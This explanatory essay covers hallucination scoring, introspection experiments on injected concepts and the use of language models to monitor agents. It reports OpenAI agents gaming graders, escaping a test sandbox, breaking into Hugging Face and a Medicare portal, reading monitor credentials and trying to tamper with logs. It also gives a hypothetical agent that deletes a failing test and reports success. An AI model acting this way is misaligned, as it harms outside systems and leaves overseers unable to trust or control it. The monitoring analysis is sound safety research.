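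### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, mainly studied hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. In one test, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

They argue that such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that produced only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, since it would give the invalid ones very low probabilities. So a model that cannot make that distinction will generate errors. Under their assumptions, its error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in an even mixture of valid and invalid ones.

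Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. The share of facts that appear once matters because it provides an estimate of how much the text leaves out altogether.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and developers train models further partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how people grade the models' answers. Of the ten prominent language model tests they examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scheme, a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

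They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. On average, an answer with a 95 per cent chance of being right gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, one with a 90 per cent chance gains nothing, and one with an 80 per cent chance loses a point. For *t* = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The rule is Chow's reject option with points in place of losses.

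To see the effect on a ranking, suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The cautious model declines to answer the remaining 40. The other model guesses, and on average gets 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
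| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

Some school and university entrance exams have long used penalties of this kind, and earlier tests for hallucination used them too. Kalai and colleagues wanted evaluators to state the threshold and use it in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence compared with all the others.

### Does grading explain the errors?

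The arithmetic shows how a model with accurate confidence can get the best score, but not how many hallucinations the grading causes. An overconfident model, like an overconfident cheque reader, would still answer when it should decline. The penalty would lower its score, but better grading alone would not enable it to identify which answers to withhold.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their scheme. It has no natural way to grade a biography that makes twenty claims, one of them false. A single penalty also punishes a harmless error as much as a dangerous one. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

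The argument has some experimental support. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that using right-or-wrong rewards to train models to reason often harms their calibration and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of questions. Their alternative has the model state its confidence with each answer and adds a Brier score to the reward. This score penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

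Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. A stated confidence of 100 per cent gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. A stated confidence of 70 per cent gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest possible. Under the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of zero. The point awarded for a right answer removes the incentive to do this. Damani and colleagues report that the method improves both accuracy and calibration.

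Evaluators seem to have been slow to change. In November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues published their proposal, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* still described the vast majority of tests as grading answers either right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues had already listed all eight tests it named, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

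A reader can look up the year in a statement such as "I am fairly sure the bridge opened in 1931." A statement about what happened inside the model is harder to check. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything that happened inside the model.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by putting a known state into Anthropic's Claude models. The experiment had four steps:

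1. Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a set of numbers that represents bread.
2. A prompt told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one.
3. While the model processed the question and answered, Lindsey added the numbers for bread to its activations at one layer of the network. In control trials he added nothing.
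4. Another language model judged whether the answer reported an injected thought and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The standard Claude models reported no injections in 100 control trials. When Lindsey injected the same concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions, the models did not say yes more often, which counts against a general bias towards agreement.

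The timing also matters, because a model that has just written three sentences about bread could infer from its own text that somebody has tampered with it. In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before it had mentioned the concept. Lindsey required a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it described, and to do so through the model's internal workings rather than its earlier output. A model that calls itself a neural network is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. He also wanted the model to represent the fact that it had a thought, not just have an impulse to say the word, but he had only indirect evidence for this.

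Even a successful answer can mix a true report with invention. Claude sometimes added that an injected thought felt intense or unnatural, which the experiment could not confirm. In another test, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. It normally said the word was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model tended to say it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of bread.

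When a model detects only 20 per cent of injections, its denial is very weak evidence that none occurred. If half of all trials contain an injection, a denial lowers the probability of one from 50 per cent to only 44 per cent. A report of an injection is more informative, but 100 control trials without a false alarm cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. At that rate, if unusual states were rare, most reports would be false, as most of the sepsis alerts were.

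### Detecting that something is wrong

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, injecting 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 32 per cent. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of its coherent answers at any layer.

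Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75 per cent of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly recognised the injected concepts, their wrong guesses should have resembled those concepts. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detected a disturbance and then guessed what it was. A model that answers "I detect a thought about apples" may therefore be correctly reporting a disturbance but only making a plausible guess that it concerns apples.

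Some of the apparent detection was also doubtful. At one injection setting, Qwen said yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the detection question at that setting, so a tendency to say yes under injection explains only part of the result.

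In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether the models were detecting an injection at all. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the two models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and no manipulation, Llama mostly chose the injected thought and Qwen mostly chose no manipulation. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the original test, also failed this one.

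Singh and colleagues argue that the models respond to anything irregular, much as the lamp on the billing machine lit up for any invalid digit. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside the network became too large, without representing anything about the network's thoughts. Such a rule could still be useful for detecting errors if it raised few false alarms. But if it reported internal tampering when only the prompt was odd, an engineer would look for the fault in the wrong place.

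*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma-3-27B detects concepts injected into its network. Some features react to an injected concept and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer no when asked whether there was an injection. The mechanisms for naming the concept are largely separate. Before any training in conversation, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish the two cases appeared with training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

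Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The success rate in these experiments therefore depends partly on how readily a model answers yes, just as the number of sepsis alerts depends on the alert threshold.

### When the activations and the words disagree

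In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computations of eight smaller public models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, and asked them whether anything had changed. The models did practically no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5007 in the main analysis of 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials.

The models' activations still contained information about the alterations. In two of the models, a probe that read the same activations detected the alterations with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence was lower after an alteration and separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUC of 0.647. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in much larger models. In injection trials where the model answered "no", its middle layers often favoured "yes" 10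 to 1,000 times more than in control trials, before later layers suppressed the signal.

Ferrara's models were much smaller than those of Lederman and Mahowald, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model's denial is poor evidence that nothing has happened, and that reading its activations can reveal more than asking it. But a probe needs labelled examples of each kind of event it is meant to detect, which are easy to produce for deliberate alterations and hard to find for ordinary mistakes.

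In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of the activations that a model can put into words. The researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, this identifies the concepts that the model is ready to express. The researchers call this set of representations the J-space.

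According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Most of the model's work, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, happens outside the J-space. This could explain why a model can describe some of its activity but has to guess about the rest.

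Researchers can use the lens to compare a model's self-report with something other than its words, but the comparison is not fully independent. The lens selects representations because they tend to come out as words, so the method itself produces some agreement between the J-space and what the model says. Finding "France" in the J-space shows that the model is using France, but France may be the wrong country.

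According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study takes its name from a theory of human consciousness that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop, and both wrote about the study at the company's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) disclose that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it isn't an independent replication.

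### Training a model to report on itself

Training can build the missing connection between activations and words. In Ferrara's test, a model fine-tuned to report alterations of this kind correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, though the alterations were new to it. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned to name injected concepts, including "volcano", which had not appeared in its training.

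Developers would find it more useful if a model could report its own misconduct, such as cheating on a task. The closest experiments concern habits that researchers trained into models. Lederman and Mahowald summarise work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky choices, and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked. Ferrara also cites work in which researchers explicitly trained models to report implanted behaviours.

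Reporting a habit is different from reporting a particular act, because a model may have learned that it takes risks the way it learned that Paris is in France, without observing any of its decisions. Singh and colleagues say that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged this possibility about their own experiment, in which models accurately reported how much weight they had learned to give to different factors in a decision.

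Training a model to confess to particular acts also requires somebody to know when it has misbehaved. Suppose a model cheats on 50 programming tasks and the developer's checks catch 30. If the developer rewards reports that match the checks, the model earns a reward for admitting the 30 and for denying the other 20. It may learn to confess to the kinds of cheating that the checks catch and to deny the rest. Developers can avoid wrong labels by planting known misconduct, but only for the kinds they think to plant.

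## Language models set to watch other models

Developers can have a separate program, often another language model, watch a model while it works, so they do not have to rely only on the model's reports about itself.

Developers use language models to watch other models partly because there is too much for people to check. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, open web pages and change files. If a person needs a minute to check one action, checking 10,000 takes 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI searched the records of millions of runs for misbehaviour, according to its technical report. Agents also work at all hours, and can finish a harmful action before anyone has read the previous one.

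Language models are also used as monitors because nobody can write a complete rule for whether an agent has done its job acceptably, even though a programmer can write one that blocks a forbidden web address. OpenAI points out that a hidden shortcut is cheating in some tasks and exactly what the user wanted in others. A language model can at least check the agent's actions against its instructions. This is second-order monitoring, and the monitoring model is as fallible as other language models.

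### What a monitor can see

The problems a monitor can detect depend on what it reads. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The agent finds the repair too hard, deletes the test and reports that all the tests pass. A monitor that reads only this report could miss the deletion.

| The monitor reads | What it finds here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
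| The final answer | "All tests pass", which is true | How the agent got there |
| The actions | The deletion of a test | Whether the programmer wanted the test deleted |
| The written reasoning | A plan to delete the test because the repair is hard | Anything the agent does not write down |
| The activations | A pattern like those in earlier cases of cheating | Kinds of cheating missing from the labelled cases |

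OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident wrote very openly in their chain of thought, or written reasoning, about trying to deceive the programs that graded them. That is a good reason to read this reasoning. But the investigators relied heavily on it to find these attempts, so they could easily have missed some that the models did not write about.

A monitor can check an agent's actions before or after they happen. In one mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reads any command that needs extra permissions before the computer runs it, and either blocks a risky command or asks the user. A monitor that reads the records afterwards does not delay the agent, but the agent may already have done damage.

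### How often the alarm is right

Developers test a monitor on actions that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. They measure the share of harmful actions it catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Both rates can look good even when nearly all the alarms are false, because harmful actions are so rare.

If one in 10,000 actions is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of them raises 90 true alarms. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless actions, it raises 9,999 false alarms.

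| Harmless actions flagged | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |

In this example, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. The share was higher for the first Epic sepsis alarm at Michigan, at 12 in a hundred, mainly because sepsis was hundreds of times more common than harmful actions are here. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would usually reduce true alarms too.

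The catch rate is hard to measure for the same reason. People would have to label about a million ordinary actions to find 100 harmful ones, so developers test monitors on planted misconduct or known incidents. OpenAI ran its command-checking model on records from the July incident and reported that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is encouraging, but a test on dangerous runs doesn't measure how many false alarms the model would raise on ordinary ones.

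To sort the alarms from the original monitor, A, a developer might add a second monitor, B, which has the same error rates and checks only what A has flagged. If their errors are independent, B confirms 81 of the 90 true alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, which leaves 1.2 false alarms for each true one. But if B also wrongly flags 30 per cent of the harmless actions that A flagged, about 3,000 false alarms remain, or 37 for each true one.

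B could instead look for the ten harmful actions that A missed. If its errors were independent of A's, it would find nine of them on average. But it could also catch 90 per cent of all harmful actions and still miss the same ten as A. As with Knight and Leveson's separately written programs, we can't tell from B's error rate alone how much protection it adds.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

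*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. The study used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public comparison called Helm, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a second comparison, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For each pair of models, it looked only at questions that both had got wrong, because two accurate models agree most of the time by being right.

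Each Helm question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. On average, pairs of models did so 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for the company and, where known, the models' size and basic design.

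Kim and colleagues then used some models to mark the others' answers. A judge that gets a question wrong gives credit to any model that makes the same mistake, and marks down a model that answers correctly. As a result, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A developer who uses an existing model to assess a better new one therefore risks underrating the new model.

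*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing measure of how similar two models are, which adjusts for their accuracy. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. Their results therefore match on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually match on 91 per cent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their score is 0.5. The paper's version also accounts for whether two wrong answers are the same and how much probability each model gave to every option.

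In one study, nine language models judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent right against 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not ensure impartiality.

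Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the trend continues, model monitors will become less independent as people rely on them more. Both studies measured shared mistakes with multiple-choice questions and tested models that have since been surpassed, so their percentages may not apply to current models that watch agents.

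### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers sometimes have several models vote on a verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the effective number of votes is

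*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The correlation is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always err together. Kohli measured 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. By the same formula, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, and adding more judges with this correlation can never raise the total above 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two similar sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Lardner warned of the same problem in human computers who confirmed one another's errors.

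Kohli concluded that shared difficulty explained less than a tenth of the panel's shortfall on the main set. But the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, so a question that is easy for people and hard for language models counted as easy. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, that some inputs are hard for nearly every program, could therefore account for more of the shortfall than Kohli estimated. People also disagree about these sentences more than they would about whether an agent deleted a file, so the result may not apply to monitors with clearer evidence.

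Larger panels have not solved the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kinds of question and found that 32 models were still worth only about two votes by this measure. Other measures, which compared the panel with the full range of human answers, gave between 2.3 and 6.5.

### When another model adds information

Retraining the same model to get a second judge adds little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes two judges trained from one base model by the same procedure but with different random starting points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge was worth only 0.11 of a vote. Choosing a judge from another model family did not consistently help either.

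Replacing a strong model with a weaker one can make a panel of judges more accurate. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels' accuracy rose by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of the variety in their errors rose by 25 to 56 per cent. The gains in accuracy are small, and the researchers needed to know the right answers to choose the replacements.

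Goel and colleagues found a similar benefit in training. They used small models, with 1 to 3 billion weights, to label training examples for larger ones with 7 to 9 billion. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Some of the improvement came on questions that the small model got right and the larger one got wrong even after training on correct labels, so the small model evidently contained some information that the larger one lacked.

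Two monitors can also differ in their inputs. If one copy of a model receives only the agent's final answer and another receives its actions, the second can detect the deleted test in the earlier example, even though both copies have the same weaknesses in judgement. A developer can check whether a new monitor helps by testing it on cases that the existing one got wrong.

### Three alarms at OpenAI

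In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security weaknesses. The tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off, to see the most its models could do. Instead of solving the tasks as intended, agents searched for the answers, reached the internet and concluded that Hugging Face might have the solutions. They also left one another messages on an internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents on this message board at about 1,200.

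The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm; staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call responders advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alarm followed the collapse of the internal service; staff found a break-in and took the service offline |
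| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found a connection |

OpenAI received an automatic alarm two weeks before the intrusion began, but took nine days from the start of the intrusion to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realise in early July what the message board meant.

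The sensors had worked, but people underestimated their findings. The alarm of 19 July did not mention Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection by finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asking the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The companies had compiled their records separately, so the two sets were useful as a check on each other.

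Less than three hours after the alarm of 19 July, agents also read credentials for the security tool's sensors. STAR's designers had protected their monitor from breakdown with extra copies, but a monitor that the watched system can reach also needs protection from tampering.

### Reading the reasoning sooner

OpenAI previously used models to monitor other models' written reasoning, mainly in its staff's coding agents and much less in research runs. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every model connected to tools. The monitors look for deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft and attempts to bypass security.

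OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alarms. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They now need a reason to let it continue, whereas the test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If false alarms are common, the new rule could take up much of the responders' time. Ten serious alarms a day, at half an hour each, would take five hours.

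OpenAI says that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment after studying the incident, and hindsight had improved the search methods it used in its review. The page could have prevented the break-in only if the responders had acted on it, and they had let the test continue after an earlier alarm.

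OpenAI's report of August 2026 describes the monitoring of reasoning as one layer among several, alongside stronger isolation of the test environment, changes to model training, and a clearer procedure for incidents. The company recommends several independent controls for each security aim because any one may fail. A network traffic sensor and a model that reads reasoning use different evidence, so they are less likely to fail together than two language models reading the same text. OpenAI also plans regular automated tests to check that the controls still work.

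OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alarm of 27 June and the response of 19 July, so the investigation is better evidence about the agents than about how OpenAI handled the warnings.

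The agents had also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt. OpenAI found no attempt that had altered the records its graders and monitors ultimately read. The investigators used AI models in their work. In remarks reposted by The Code, they say they had no strong reason to expect those models to sabotage the investigation. They thought they understood the agents' reasoning fairly well overall, but expected such work to become harder.

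### Eighty-four days in Australia

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but an earlier intrusion went unnoticed for about two months. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Australian government's systems did not detect the access, and an official investigation will examine why.

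Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, when staff were reviewing earlier training and test runs because of the Hugging Face incident. The company had records of what the agent had done but had not recognised the intrusion. Stored records let a later reviewer find what an earlier monitor missed, though by then the warning may be of little use to the victim.

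OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September. The total delay was 84 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Roughly eight weeks passed before OpenAI knew about the access, and a better monitor might have shortened that time. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to send the email. According to Bot Mutiny, it had meant to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

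The agency checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. It told the national cybersecurity authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. By then OpenAI had published a framework for reporting such incidents. Its six examples did not appear to include the Australian incident. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a slower track for publication, although Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. An Australian government taskforce is reviewing whether the country's procedures suit incidents caused by AI.
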